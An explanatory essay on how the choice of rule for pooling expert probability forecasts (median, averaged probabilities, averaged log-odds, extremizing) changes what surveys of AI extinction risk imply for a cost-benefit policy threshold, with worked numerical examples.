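# How the method of pooling expert forecasts changes what AI risk surveys imply for policy

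## From a set of expert forecasts to a number for policy

Opinion pooling means combining several people's probabilities for the same event into one. Meteorologists do this with rival weather models, and epidemiologists and economic forecasters do it too. People who study catastrophic risk from AI now face the same task. When surveyed on how likely advanced AI is to kill everyone or permanently strip humanity of control over its future, AI scientists and experienced forecasters give answers ranging from almost zero to well over one half. A government that wants to weigh a rule on AI development against its cost needs either a single probability or a way to decide without one.

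The choice between median and mean makes a large difference in the field's best-known survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports 1,321 AI researchers' answers on the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so multiplying the risk by the size of the loss gives a result more than three times as large with the mean. The mean is higher because most answers are low and a minority of high ones pulls it up. When answers are spread more evenly, the gap can disappear. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% band and a mean of 50.5% for the audience at a Harvard event, who answered an adapted version of the question.

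In September 2026 these figures reached a wider public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views. According to the article, the post made "p(doom)", industry shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction, a question for lawmakers and investors. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put his own estimate above 10% within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such a number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She is right that nobody has derived it from observed frequencies. But a legislature still has to adopt or refuse a given safeguard, and if it decides by comparing costs with expected benefits, its choice treats the risk as above or below some level. The forecasts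 may be poor, but they are among the few sources it can use to judge whether the risk exceeds that level.

Pooling also requires everyone to be forecasting the same thing. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years, while the survey question also covers disempowerment and sets no deadline, so no formula can sensibly combine the two.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They are zero at 50% and negative below it, and they fall without limit as *p* approaches zero.

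The logarithm is useful because evidence adds up on this scale. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have, and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive in someone with the disease as in someone without it. A positive result multiplies a patient's odds by ten, which adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to their log-odds wherever they started. The change in probability depends heavily on the starting point. For a patient who started at 0.1%, the odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, which is a probability of about 1%, while a patient who started at 50% would rise to 91%.

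Five invented forecasters will make the arithmetic concrete. They are all considering the same event, a catastrophe that AI causes before the end of the century, and they give it 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. (Real surveys show spreads at least this wide.)

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
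| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

In probability, the two most worried forecasters are 40 percentage points apart and the two least worried are less than a tenth of a point apart. In log-odds, the gaps between neighbours are all about the same, between 2.2 and 2.4. The scale therefore determines whether the disagreement between 0.01% and 0.1% is trivial or as serious as the one between 10% and 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, treat this as a judgment that someone has to make. They discuss it for scoring rules, the formulas that reward forecasters for accuracy. Choosing the logarithmic rule means treating 0.01 and 0.001 as quite different forecasts, while choosing the quadratic rule means treating them as nearly the same. Much of the dispute over pooling is about how much such differences should count.

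### The median

Survey authors usually report the median as their main result. This is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and for the example panel it is 1%.

There are decent reasons to use the median. In any large survey a few people misread the question or answer carelessly, and a few stray answers of 100% can shift the mean while leaving the median where it was. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) offers the median because it is insensitive to outliers. When the number of forecasters is odd, the median is also the same whether forecasts are pooled as probabilities or as log-odds, because the same forecaster is in the middle on both scales.

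Some evidence also supports using the median. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gathered forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. When the Forecasting Research Institute wrote *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. On those, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation. This is good evidence for pooling forecasts rather than relying on one person. It is weaker evidence for choosing the median over other ways of pooling, because the comparison was with individuals and the questions were about things like AI benchmark scores and the price of hydrogen a few years out.

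The median doesn't take into account how far each forecast is from the middle. If the forecaster at 50% moved to 99%, or down to 2%, the example panel's median would still be 1%. It would also still be 1% if the lowest forecast rose ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%. This isn't a defect for someone who wants to know what a typical expert thinks, but it is one when the pooled figure is used in a cost-benefit calculation, where the size of each probability matters as well as its rank.

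### A policy and its action threshold

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would cost 2 units of money and reduce the probability of a 1,000-unit loss by one tenth. This reduction is relative, so a probability of 10% would fall to 9%, and a probability of 1% would fall to 0.9%.

The standard tool for this decision is expected cost, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Without the rule, the expected cost is *p* × 1,000. With the rule, the probability drops to 0.9*p* and the government pays 2 units for certain, so the expected cost is 0.9*p* × 1,000 + 2. The rule is worth having when the second sum is smaller than the first, which is to say when the expected saving exceeds the price:

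*p* × 0.1 × 1,000 > 2

The left side is 100*p*, so the condition is *p* > 0.02. The action threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which the policy is worth its cost, is 2%. In general it is

threshold = cost of the policy ÷ (share of the risk it removes × size of the loss)

The formula for the threshold does not include a forecast of the catastrophe. The threshold is lower when the rule is cheaper or more effective, or when the loss it guards against is larger. People dispute the size of the loss and the effect of the rule about as fiercely as they dispute *p*, but holding both fixed isolates the effect of the probability on the decision.

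Each forecaster can multiply their own probability by 1,000 and by one tenth to estimate what the rule would save. The results are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 units. The rule's price is 2 units, so three forecasters would reject it and two would accept it.

The median forecaster, at 1%, is among those who reject the rule. With an odd number of forecasters, the median is above the threshold exactly when a majority of the forecasts are. A government that uses the median in its cost-benefit analysis is therefore, in effect, holding a majority vote among its experts, and how much each expert thinks is at stake doesn't affect the result. The three who reject the rule expect net losses of between 1 and 2 units, while the two who accept it expect net gains of 8 and 48. Averaging the five probabilities instead gives 12.2%, which is far above the threshold, so the government adopts the rule.

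That reversal doesn't show which of the two figures is better. The forecaster who said 50% may be badly wrong, in which case using the average lets one person's error determine the result.

### Five positions on pooling

Apart from the median, five approaches have serious defenders. The first is to average the probabilities themselves, with or without weights, which statisticians call the linear pool. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it using the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. The second is to average the log-odds and convert the result back into a probability. This is called the geometric pool because it is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. Third, some forecasting researchers extremize, multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1, arguing that people who each hold different evidence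 are jointly entitled to more confidence than any one of them alone. The fourth approach, track-record weighting, gives more weight to people whose past forecasts were more accurate. The statistician Roger Cooke proposed in 1991 to set the weights by testing the experts on questions with known answers. The fifth is to keep the forecasts separate, as a set of probabilities, and look for a policy that makes sense across the set.

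Mathematicians have proved a good deal about the formal properties of pooling rules, but Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that these results don't settle which rule to use in practice, because the right formula depends on what the numbers represent and how their sources are related. They also show how easily the choice of rule can seem not to matter. Given two reports of 30% and 80%, averaging the probabilities gives 55%, averaging the log-odds gives 57%, and multiplying the odds, which is an extreme form of extremizing, gives 63%. Anyone who acts when an event is more likely than not would act in all three cases, but with a threshold of 60% they would act only in the third. Policies against catastrophe have thresholds far from 50%, so two pooling rules that usually agree on whether an event is more likely than not can still imply different policies.

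### Why AI catastrophe is a hard case

Neyman and Roughgarden introduce pooling with the example of a hurricane approaching Miami. Three equally trusted weather models estimate the chance of a direct hit at 10%, 25% and 70%, and the governor of Florida wants one number before deciding whether to evacuate. The median is 25%, the geometric pool about 31% and the linear pool 35%. The governor may well make the same decision at 25% as at 35%. The pooling method matters more on the example panel, where the linear pool is twelve times the median. The panel's forecasts span several orders of magnitude, and most are close to zero, where a tiny difference in probability can be a very large difference in log-odds. Both features are typical of forecasts about AI catastrophe.

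The governor also has the advantage that hurricanes recur. After a few seasons the meteorologist can see which model did best and which way of combining the models would have worked well for Miami. An AI catastrophe, at least if it means extinction, can happen only once. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain of extreme stakes where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to assess the forecasts, and if it doesn't, the outcome will be only weak evidence about who was right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe this century at 0.01% and another puts it at 10%, and the century ends without one. They gave that outcome probabilities of 99.99% and 90%. After a wait of more than seventy years, the evidence would favour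 the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.11, although their forecasts of catastrophe differed by a factor of a thousand.

The XPT's organisers hoped to learn whether they could decide whose long-run forecasts to trust by scoring people on questions that resolve sooner. Across the 38 resolved questions, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the long-run risks, so the best near-term forecasters were about as worried as the worst.

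## The case for averaging probabilities

The linear pool averages the forecasters' probabilities, and it can let some people count for more than others. Each forecaster has a weight, no weight is negative, and the weights sum to 1. The pooled probability is

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

*Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew's 2024 survey of the field, gives the example of three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. With equal weights, their average is 50%. If the third epidemiologist gets a weight of only one fifth because they don't work on polio directly, and the other two get two fifths each, the average falls to 46%.

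Averaging the example panel's forecasts with equal weights gives 12.2%. That probability led the government to adopt the example policy, with an expected net gain of 10.2 units. More than four fifths of that average comes from the one forecaster who said 50%, so defenders of the linear pool have to explain why one person should have so much influence.

The averaged probability has some merit as a summary of the panel. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows that the linear pool has the smallest average squared distance from the experts' own probabilities. But 0.01% and 1% are close together when measured by squared distance, so this argument will only persuade someone who already thinks that differences in probability matter more than differences in log-odds.

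### Not knowing which expert is right

Suppose a box holds two coins. One lands heads half the time and the other lands heads once in 10,000 throws. Someone picks a coin at random and throws it. Using the law of total probability, we can find the chance of heads by multiplying the chance of picking each coin by the chance that it lands heads, then adding the results.

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 0.01% = 25.005%

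In 20,000 rounds, the fair coin would be chosen about 10,000 times and produce about 5,000 heads, while the other coin would produce about one, which confirms the 25% figure. Averaging the log-odds, which are 0 and −9.21, gives about −4.6, or a probability of 1%. Anyone who sold bets on heads at that price would soon be bankrupt. If heads stood for the catastrophe in the example policy, a government using 25% would adopt the rule and a government using 1% would reject it.

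*Average probabilities, not log odds* applies the same reasoning to a case where one expert's probabilities are well calibrated and use all the available information, while the other experts' probabilities add nothing useful. You can't tell which expert is the good one, even after seeing their answers. The experts are then like the coins, and each expert's weight in the linear pool is the probability that they have the right model. Equal weights mean that you have no reason to favour anyone.

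Seeing the experts' answers can change how much weight each should get. If an answer of 0.01% makes you suspect that the expert who gave it hasn't thought about the question, or knows something the others don't, the weights should no longer be equal. The mixture argument still supports a linear pool, but with different weights. It stops applying when several experts each hold part of the truth, because then no single expert's model is the right one.

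Online debates about pooling often use the example of two coins, one with a 99% chance of heads and the other with a 1% chance. This example rules out taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, which gives 9.9% for both heads and tails when the two should sum to 100%. But it can't show whether to average probabilities or log-odds, because both methods give 50%. The coins' log-odds are +4.6 and −4.6, which average to zero, or 50%. The methods agree here because the two probabilities are equally far from 50% on opposite sides. Forecasts of AI catastrophe mostly lie well below 50%, where the two methods give different results.

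### Averaging the experts' own cost estimates

Instead of pooling probabilities, a government could ask each expert for a complete cost-benefit analysis of the example policy. Net of the policy's price of 2 units, the five estimates of its value would be −1.99, −1.9, −1, +8 and +48. Their mean is 10.2, the same as the linear pool gives.

Valuing a policy with the average probability gives the average of the advisers' valuations. The expected cost of a catastrophe is its probability times a fixed loss, so averaging the probabilities before multiplying gives the same result as averaging afterwards. No other pooling rule guarantees this. A government that uses the median values the policy at −1, although its advisers' average valuation is +10.2. This arithmetic doesn't prove that a government ought to average its advisers' valuations, but someone who prefers another rule should be able to explain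 why the policy is worth less than the advisers think on average.

The agreement also depends on the experts giving the same estimate of the loss. Suppose one expert gives the catastrophe a 10% chance and estimates the loss at 2,000 units, while another gives it a 1% chance and estimates the loss at 100. Their expected losses are 200 and 1, with a mean of 100.5. Multiplying the average probability by the average loss instead gives 5.5% of 1,050, or about 58. When experts who give higher probabilities also estimate larger losses, averaging the two quantities separately understates the average expected loss.

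Averaging probabilities also doesn't work for quantities that aren't proportional to the probability. If one expert puts the annual risk of catastrophe at a constant 1% and another at a constant 0.01%, their expected waits are 100 and 10,000 years, which average 5,050 years. But their average annual risk of 0.505% implies a wait of only 198 years. Averaging probabilities therefore suits a decision about one probability and one fixed loss, while someone interested in the expected wait should average the waits.

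### What the axioms require

Mathematicians have also defended the linear pool by listing properties that a pooling rule should have and working out which rules have them all. One property, eventwise independence, requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event. Another, unanimity preservation, requires the pool to agree with the forecasters when they all agree. Aczél and Wagner in 1980, and McConway in 1981, proved that linear pools are the only rules with both properties when there are at least three possible outcomes.

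To see why, suppose exactly one of three things happens: AI causes human extinction, AI permanently disempowers humanity, or neither. The pooled probability of "extinction or disempowerment" must equal the sum of the pooled probabilities of extinction and disempowerment. By eventwise independence, each pooled probability depends only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event. Adding the forecasters' probabilities before pooling must therefore give the same result as adding them after pooling. Among rules that always produce numbers between 0 and 1, only weighted sums have this property, and unanimity requires the weights to add up to 1.

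The theorem requires at least three outcomes, but many AI surveys ask a single yes-or-no question. For such a question, averaging the log-odds also has both properties, so the theorem is no reason to prefer the linear pool unless someone divides the catastrophe into different kinds.

When a question has more than two possible outcomes, both ways of averaging log-odds have problems. If the log-odds are averaged separately for each outcome, the resulting probabilities can fail to sum to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of three events, exactly one of which must happen, and three experts who each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Each event gets a pooled probability of 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Taking the geometric mean for each outcome and rescaling the results to sum to 1 fixes the total, but Elkin and Pettigrew show that it can change a probability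 the forecasters agree on. In their example, two forecasters both give "no rain" exactly 50% but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light, and the pooled probability of no rain is above 50%.

The effect can be much larger for small risks. Suppose two experts both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%. One splits this into 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, and the other does the reverse. The geometric mean is 3% for each kind of catastrophe and 90% for neither. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 100%, the total risk of catastrophe is 6.25%, while the linear pool gives 10%. If both kinds are equally bad, both experts would support a rule with an action threshold of 8%, but a government using the geometric pool would reject it.

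Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, add a practical argument for eventwise independence. If the pooled probability of snow depends only on forecasts of snow, adding a question about hail can't change it. They are less convinced that the property helps a panel reach the truth. It's odd to insist that the pooled probability of "snow or wind" ignore what the forecasters think about snow and wind separately. The theorem also requires each person's weight to be the same for every event. A panel might want its security specialists to count for more on AI-enabled attacks and its machine-learning researchers to count for more on loss of control, but varying the weights by event can produce probabilities that don't sum to 1. Dietrich and List conclude that the linear pool is defensible as a fair procedure for representing a group's opinions but not as a way of tracking the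 evidence.

An example in Mongin (2015), *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, shows that unanimity preservation can fail badly, even though it looks harder to deny. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, put it back, and tell nobody its colour. An observer asks each person how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both people answer 10%, every linear pool gives 10%, but the observer can work out that both drew white and that the event has certainly happened.

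The failure disappears once the two people hear each other's answers, since both then revise to 100%. The axiom is therefore safest for forecasters who have already shared what they know. *Support for Geometric Pooling* describes a broader result for forecasters who started from the same probabilities and differ only in their evidence. Except in trivial cases, no linear pool that gives each of them some weight can match the conclusion of a Bayesian who treats their forecasts as evidence. This doesn't affect the mixture argument, because that argument concerns people with rival models.

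### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Economists have arrived at the linear pool from the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that this is wrong when people hold different beliefs, and give a duel as an example.

Suppose two men have agreed to a duel, and either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, losing (and dying) at −5, and no duel at 0. A man who expects to win with probability *q* values the duel at *q* − 5(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above five sixths. Both are at least 85% sure of winning, so both want to fight, and under the Pareto principle, society should prefer the duel. But they can't both be justified in their confidence. Whoever wins, the average of their values is −2, so a society that averaged their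 values would oppose the duel regardless of who it thought would win.

Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, where people agree on a choice because their disagreements about the facts and about what they want happen to cancel out. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some dislike their traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. He argues that their agreement gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge.

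The unrestricted principle also causes a formal problem. Earlier theorems had shown that if society and its members all maximise expected utility, and society obeys the full Pareto principle, then in general it can't combine its members' differing beliefs and values without letting one person dictate. Gilboa and colleagues avoid this with a weaker principle that applies only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too.

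From this they prove that society's probabilities must be a linear combination of its members' probabilities, and its values a linear combination of theirs. The proof starts with an event that everyone considers 50% likely. Everyone agrees on the probabilities for a bet on the event and the same bet against it, and is indifferent between the two, so society must also give the event 50%. The theorem assumes that any event can be divided into smaller and smaller ones, which provides enough cases of agreement to determine society's probabilities for disputed events too.

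The result is striking because the condition applies only where people agree, while the conclusion covers events on which they don't. But it supports the 12.2% figure less than it may appear to. The coefficients must sum to 1, but the basic theorem allows them to be unequal or negative, and it allows one person to have all the weight. Further conditions can rule out the last two possibilities. The theorem is also about members of a society, whose wishes deserve respect as such. A government consults AI experts because they may know something, and it can respect an expert's opinion without thinking it likely to be true.

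Later work has qualified the restricted condition. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that people may agree on a probability only because they each have different private information, as in the urn example, and that society shouldn't necessarily follow them in that case. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes respecting a unanimous choice only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The duel fails this test because those beliefs would have to give the first gentleman both more than a five-sixths chance of winning and less than a one-sixth chance.

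For the example policy, the experts share the same values and differ only about the probability, so their disagreements can't cancel in the way the duellists' do. If all five thought the rule was worth adopting, all five probabilities would be above 2%, so any average of them with non-negative weights would be too.

### When one high answer settles the matter

The most common complaint about the linear pool is that a single high forecast sets a floor under it. If one of five forecasters says 50% and the other four say zero, the pool is still 10%. That is five times the 2% action threshold in the example policy, so the four sceptics can't get the rule rejected. Even in a panel of 24, one answer of 50% would be enough to pass it. A single very low answer similarly sets a ceiling, but with five forecasters the ceiling is 80%, which is too far above the threshold to matter much.

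A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates the complaint with a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning with random numbers at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. A reply in the same discussion applies the same numbers to the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within the next year. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth, who says one in ten, is the person to listen to, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

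The reply is sound but limited. Everybody knows roughly how lotteries work, so the person who said one in ten should have had almost no weight, and the linear pool permits that. The pool's result therefore depends heavily on the choice of equal weights. On the example panel, however, the weights would have to be very unequal to change the decision. A weight of just over 4% on the forecaster at 50% takes the pool past 2%, whatever the other forecasts are, so a government must be almost certain that this forecaster is wrong to reject the policy.

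*A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) proposes a way to reduce the influence of outliers automatically. Each expert repeatedly averages everyone's opinions, giving more weight to those closest to their own, until all the opinions converge. With forecasts of 90%, 5% and 20%, the ordinary mean is 38.3% and this method gives 31.8%. The lower figure is an improvement only if minority opinions are more likely to be wrong, and the virus example shows that they needn't be.

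A related complaint is that the precision of low forecasts barely affects the average, so someone who has spent years establishing that a risk is one in a million rather than one in a thousand may reasonably feel ignored. If the lowest forecaster on the example panel changed her answer from 0.01% to one in a billion, the average would fall from 12.222% to 12.220%. If the three lowest forecasts all became zero, it would still be 12%.

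*Average probabilities, not log odds* offers several replies. One is that an extreme probability needn't rest on strong evidence. Suppose two experts forecast the next 20 tosses of a coin. The first treats all sequences as equally likely and so gives any particular sequence about a one-in-a-million chance. The second gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The first expert's probability is more extreme, but the second expert claims to know something remarkable. Another reply is that one unreliable forecaster among five can move the average probability by at most 20 percentage points, but can move the average log odds by any amount.

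For the example policy, the gap between 0.01% and one in a billion is worth at most a hundredth of a unit, even if the low forecaster is certainly right, while the gap between 1% and 50% is worth 49 units. The linear pool therefore doesn't ignore information the government needs when it treats 0.01% and one in a billion as nearly the same. But if the low forecaster's precision is a sign that she understands the problem better than the others do, she should have more weight, and equal weights will overstate the risk.

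### New evidence and fixed weights

A drawback of the linear pool is that its result can depend on whether forecasts are averaged before or after new evidence arrives. Take the forecasters on the example panel who said 50% and 1%, and suppose an alarming AI incident occurs. Both had thought such an incident had a 50% chance of happening if a catastrophe was coming and a 5% chance if it wasn't, so the incident multiplies each forecaster's odds of catastrophe by ten. The first goes from 50% to 90.9% and the second from 1% to 9.2%, and their new average is 50%. If the government had averaged their forecasts before the incident, it would have started at 25.5% and updated to 77.4% on the same evidence.

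A main reason some statisticians prefer averaging log-odds is that the linear pool lacks external Bayesianity, which means its result can depend on whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their probabilities are pooled. Dietrich and List note that someone with relevant information can therefore manipulate the result by choosing when to release it. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that, by a theorem of Madansky's, the order makes no difference only if one forecaster has all the weight, the forecasters already agree on how likely the evidence was, or they agree on the probability of the event once they have the evidence.

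Elkin and Pettigrew don't think this is a serious defect, because the weights ought to change. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, one confident that a certain horse won yesterday and the other confident that it lost. When the newspaper reports that it won, the first has the better record and deserves more weight today. Under a result by Raiffa, each person's new weight is their old weight multiplied by the probability they gave to the evidence, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. In the AI example, the worried forecaster had given the incident a probability of 27.5% and the other had given it 5.45%. Their weights change from 50% each to 83.5% and 16.5%, and the new weighted average is 77.4%, the same as pooling first.

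The mixture argument leads to the same correction. If a weight is the probability that someone's model is right, it should rise when that model predicted the evidence better. But to make the correction, the government has to know how likely each forecaster thought the incident was before it happened. A survey that collects only the probability of catastrophe doesn't provide that figure. Averaging each new round with equal weights would put this pair at 50% rather than 77.4%.

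## The case for averaging log-odds

The geometric pool takes the same kind of weighted average as the linear pool, but of the forecasters' log-odds instead of their probabilities:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁ ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) + … + *w*ₙ ln(*p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ))

The example panel's log-odds sum to −22.91, so their equally weighted average is −4.58, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 98, or a probability of 1.0%. At that probability, the example policy saves about 1 unit and costs 2. A government using the geometric pool would therefore reject the policy, while one using the linear pool's 12.2% would adopt it.

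Statisticians often define the rule as the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled so that the results sum to 100%. For a yes-or-no event, this gives the same result as averaging log-odds. On the example panel, the geometric mean is 0.87% for catastrophe and 85.05% for no catastrophe. Dividing each by their total, 85.92%, gives 1.0% and 99.0%. The two methods agree because rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the two figures, and the ratio of two geometric means is the geometric mean of the ratios, which here are the odds.

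The result is close to the panel's median only because the five log-odds are almost evenly spaced. Unlike the median, the geometric pool depends on the exact value of every forecast. If the forecaster at 50% moved to 99%, the pool would rise to 2.5% and the government would adopt the rule. The same would happen if the lowest forecaster moved from 0.01% to 0.9%. This is harder to accept, because she would still think the rule costs more than it saves. Supporters of the geometric pool have to explain why her change of mind should count for as much as a move from 50% to near certainty.

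### Averaging the evidence

Their usual explanation is that log-odds measure evidence, as in the example of the disease test. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, Neyman writes this as a sum:

new log-odds = prior log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the event will happen, divided by how probable it is if the event won't. Its logarithm is the weight of the evidence. If all the forecasters started from the same prior, averaging their updated log-odds gives the prior log-odds plus the average weight of evidence. The geometric pool is therefore the probability that a forecaster with that prior would reach after seeing evidence of average weight.

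Suppose everyone on the example panel started at 1%. To reach 50%, the most worried forecaster must have seen evidence that was 99 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. The forecaster at 10% saw evidence favouring catastrophe by a factor of 11, and the one at 1% saw nothing that changed their estimate. The other two saw evidence against catastrophe, by factors of about 10 and 101. The evidence for and against almost cancels, so the geometric pool returns to 1.0%. Moving from 1% to the linear pool's 12.2% would require evidence favouring catastrophe by a factor of nearly 14, although the panel's evidence is about equally strong on both sides.

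Averaging log-odds is right if the forecasters all saw the same evidence. If each saw different evidence, adding is better, which is the main argument for extremizing. Tammet and colleagues point out that averaging is also exact when two people have independent evidence but each reports twice the log-odds their evidence supports. Suppose both start from even odds and their evidence supports odds of 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, but they report 1 to 100 and 1 to 10,000. Combining the evidence correctly gives 1 to 1,000, and so does the geometric mean of the reported odds.

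Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, give an example of a coin with unknown bias. Two people start with the same flat prior over the possible biases. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Averaging their probabilities for each possible bias produces a distribution with two peaks, although their combined data suggest a fair coin. The geometric pool has a single peak at 50%, exactly as if one person had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. The peak is in the right place, but the two people saw 200 tosses in total, so the pool reflects only half the evidence.

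That example pools opinions about the coin's bias, while AI surveys ask for the probability of an event, and the difference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose two engineers start out thinking every failure rate is equally likely, and each tests 98 copies of a device. One sees nine failures and the other sees none, so they give the next copy a 10% and a 1% chance of failing. Someone who started with the same view and had all 196 results would say 5.1%. Averaging the engineers' probabilities gives 5.5%, which is closer than the 3.2% from averaging their log-odds. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, for equal samples and a wide family of priors, geometric pooling of opinions about the rate gives the same prediction as an arithmetic average of the individual predictions. The evidence argument can thus favour the linear pool when people form their forecasts by counting cases.

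It also assumes a shared prior. When forecasters start from different priors, the geometric pool averages their priors along with their evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that someone who consults an expert may want only the expert's evidence and prefer to keep their own prior.

### Errors around a common target

A second argument doesn't need a shared prior. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, explain why average probabilities are often too close to 50%. A probability can't go below zero, so random errors in judging a small risk can push the estimate up much further than down.

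Suppose the evidence supports 1% and two forecasters each misjudge the odds by a factor of ten, in opposite directions. They report 9.2% and 0.1%. Averaging their probabilities gives 4.6%, while averaging their log-odds recovers the 1%. Both forecasters are wrong here, whereas in the mixture argument for the linear pool, one of them has the right model and nobody knows which. The forecasts could be the same in both cases, so the choice of pooling rule depends on why the forecasters disagree.

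Satopää and colleagues tested a method that is closely related to the geometric pool but averages probits instead of log-odds (probits also stretch the scale near 0% and 100%). They warn that averages of this kind treat all disagreement as noise. If people disagree because they know different things, averaging discards some of what they know.

No average can handle every pattern of private knowledge. In Mongin's urn example, where two answers of 10% together prove that the event has happened, the geometric and linear pools both give 10%. Neyman describes a condition called informational substitutes, which excludes such cases by requiring that each new piece of information be worth less to someone who already has others. Forecasters who read mostly the same papers about AI probably come closer to meeting this condition than the two people in the urn example.

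### Pooling before or after new evidence

Unlike the linear pool, the geometric pool is externally Bayesian. For the forecasters at 50% and 1%, it gives 9.1% before the AI incident. The incident multiplies both forecasters' odds by ten, and multiplying the pool's odds by ten gives 50.1%. If the forecasters update first, to 90.9% and 9.2%, pooling their new forecasts also gives 50.1%. The results match because the incident adds 2.3 to each forecaster's log-odds, and therefore to the average.

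Neyman and Roughgarden cite a 1984 result by Genest that the geometric pool is externally Bayesian and preserves unanimity. Because of the first property, a government can update an old survey's pooled figure on later events without asking the forecasters again, provided they would agree on how strongly those events count. Other rules have both properties, but Neyman and Roughgarden consider the geometric pool the most natural.

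The property holds only if the weights stay fixed. With weights of 83.5% and 16.5%, which made the linear pool consistent for this pair, the geometric pool after the incident is 82%, compared with 50.1% from pooling first. A government that gives more weight to forecasters who have predicted well therefore gives up the consistency that made the geometric pool attractive.

### Scores and stakes

Neyman and Roughgarden also link each pooling rule to a way of scoring forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose an adviser who faces this penalty knows only that one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50% and another puts it at 1%. If she copies one of them at random, her expected penalty is 2.65 if the catastrophe happens and 0.35 if it doesn't. Reporting the geometric pool of 9.1% lowers both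 figures by 0.26, and no other report guarantees her an improvement that large. The linear pool of 25.5% lowers her expected penalty by much more if the catastrophe happens, but by only 0.06 if it doesn't.

The linear pool gives the best guarantee under a quadratic score, so the result is a reason to prefer the geometric pool only if the logarithmic score measures what matters. If a catastrophe happens, the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of 0.01% twice as much as a forecast of 1%. But a government following either forecast would have rejected the example policy and would lose the same 1,000 units.

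### The insider and the outsider

Suppose an outsider with only general knowledge puts a risk at 10%, and an insider who has studied it closely says one in 1,000. The geometric pool is 1.04%. If the insider had said one in 10,000, it would be 0.33%, while the linear pool would fall only from 5.05% to 5.005%. Defenders of the geometric pool conclude that averaging probabilities throws away the insider's knowledge. Under the geometric pool, her answer could also change a decision, because a government that acts on risks above 0.5% would adopt a policy at 1.04% and reject it at 0.33%.

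The obvious objection is that we know from the story who is better informed. If the government knows that too, it should give the insider more weight under either rule. With 90% of the weight on her, the linear pool falls to 1.09%, close to the geometric result. But it would still be 1.01% if she said one in 10,000, because the outsider's forecast alone contributes one percentage point. Unequal weighting therefore mostly answers the complaint that the linear pool is too high, but does little about its insensitivity to small probabilities.

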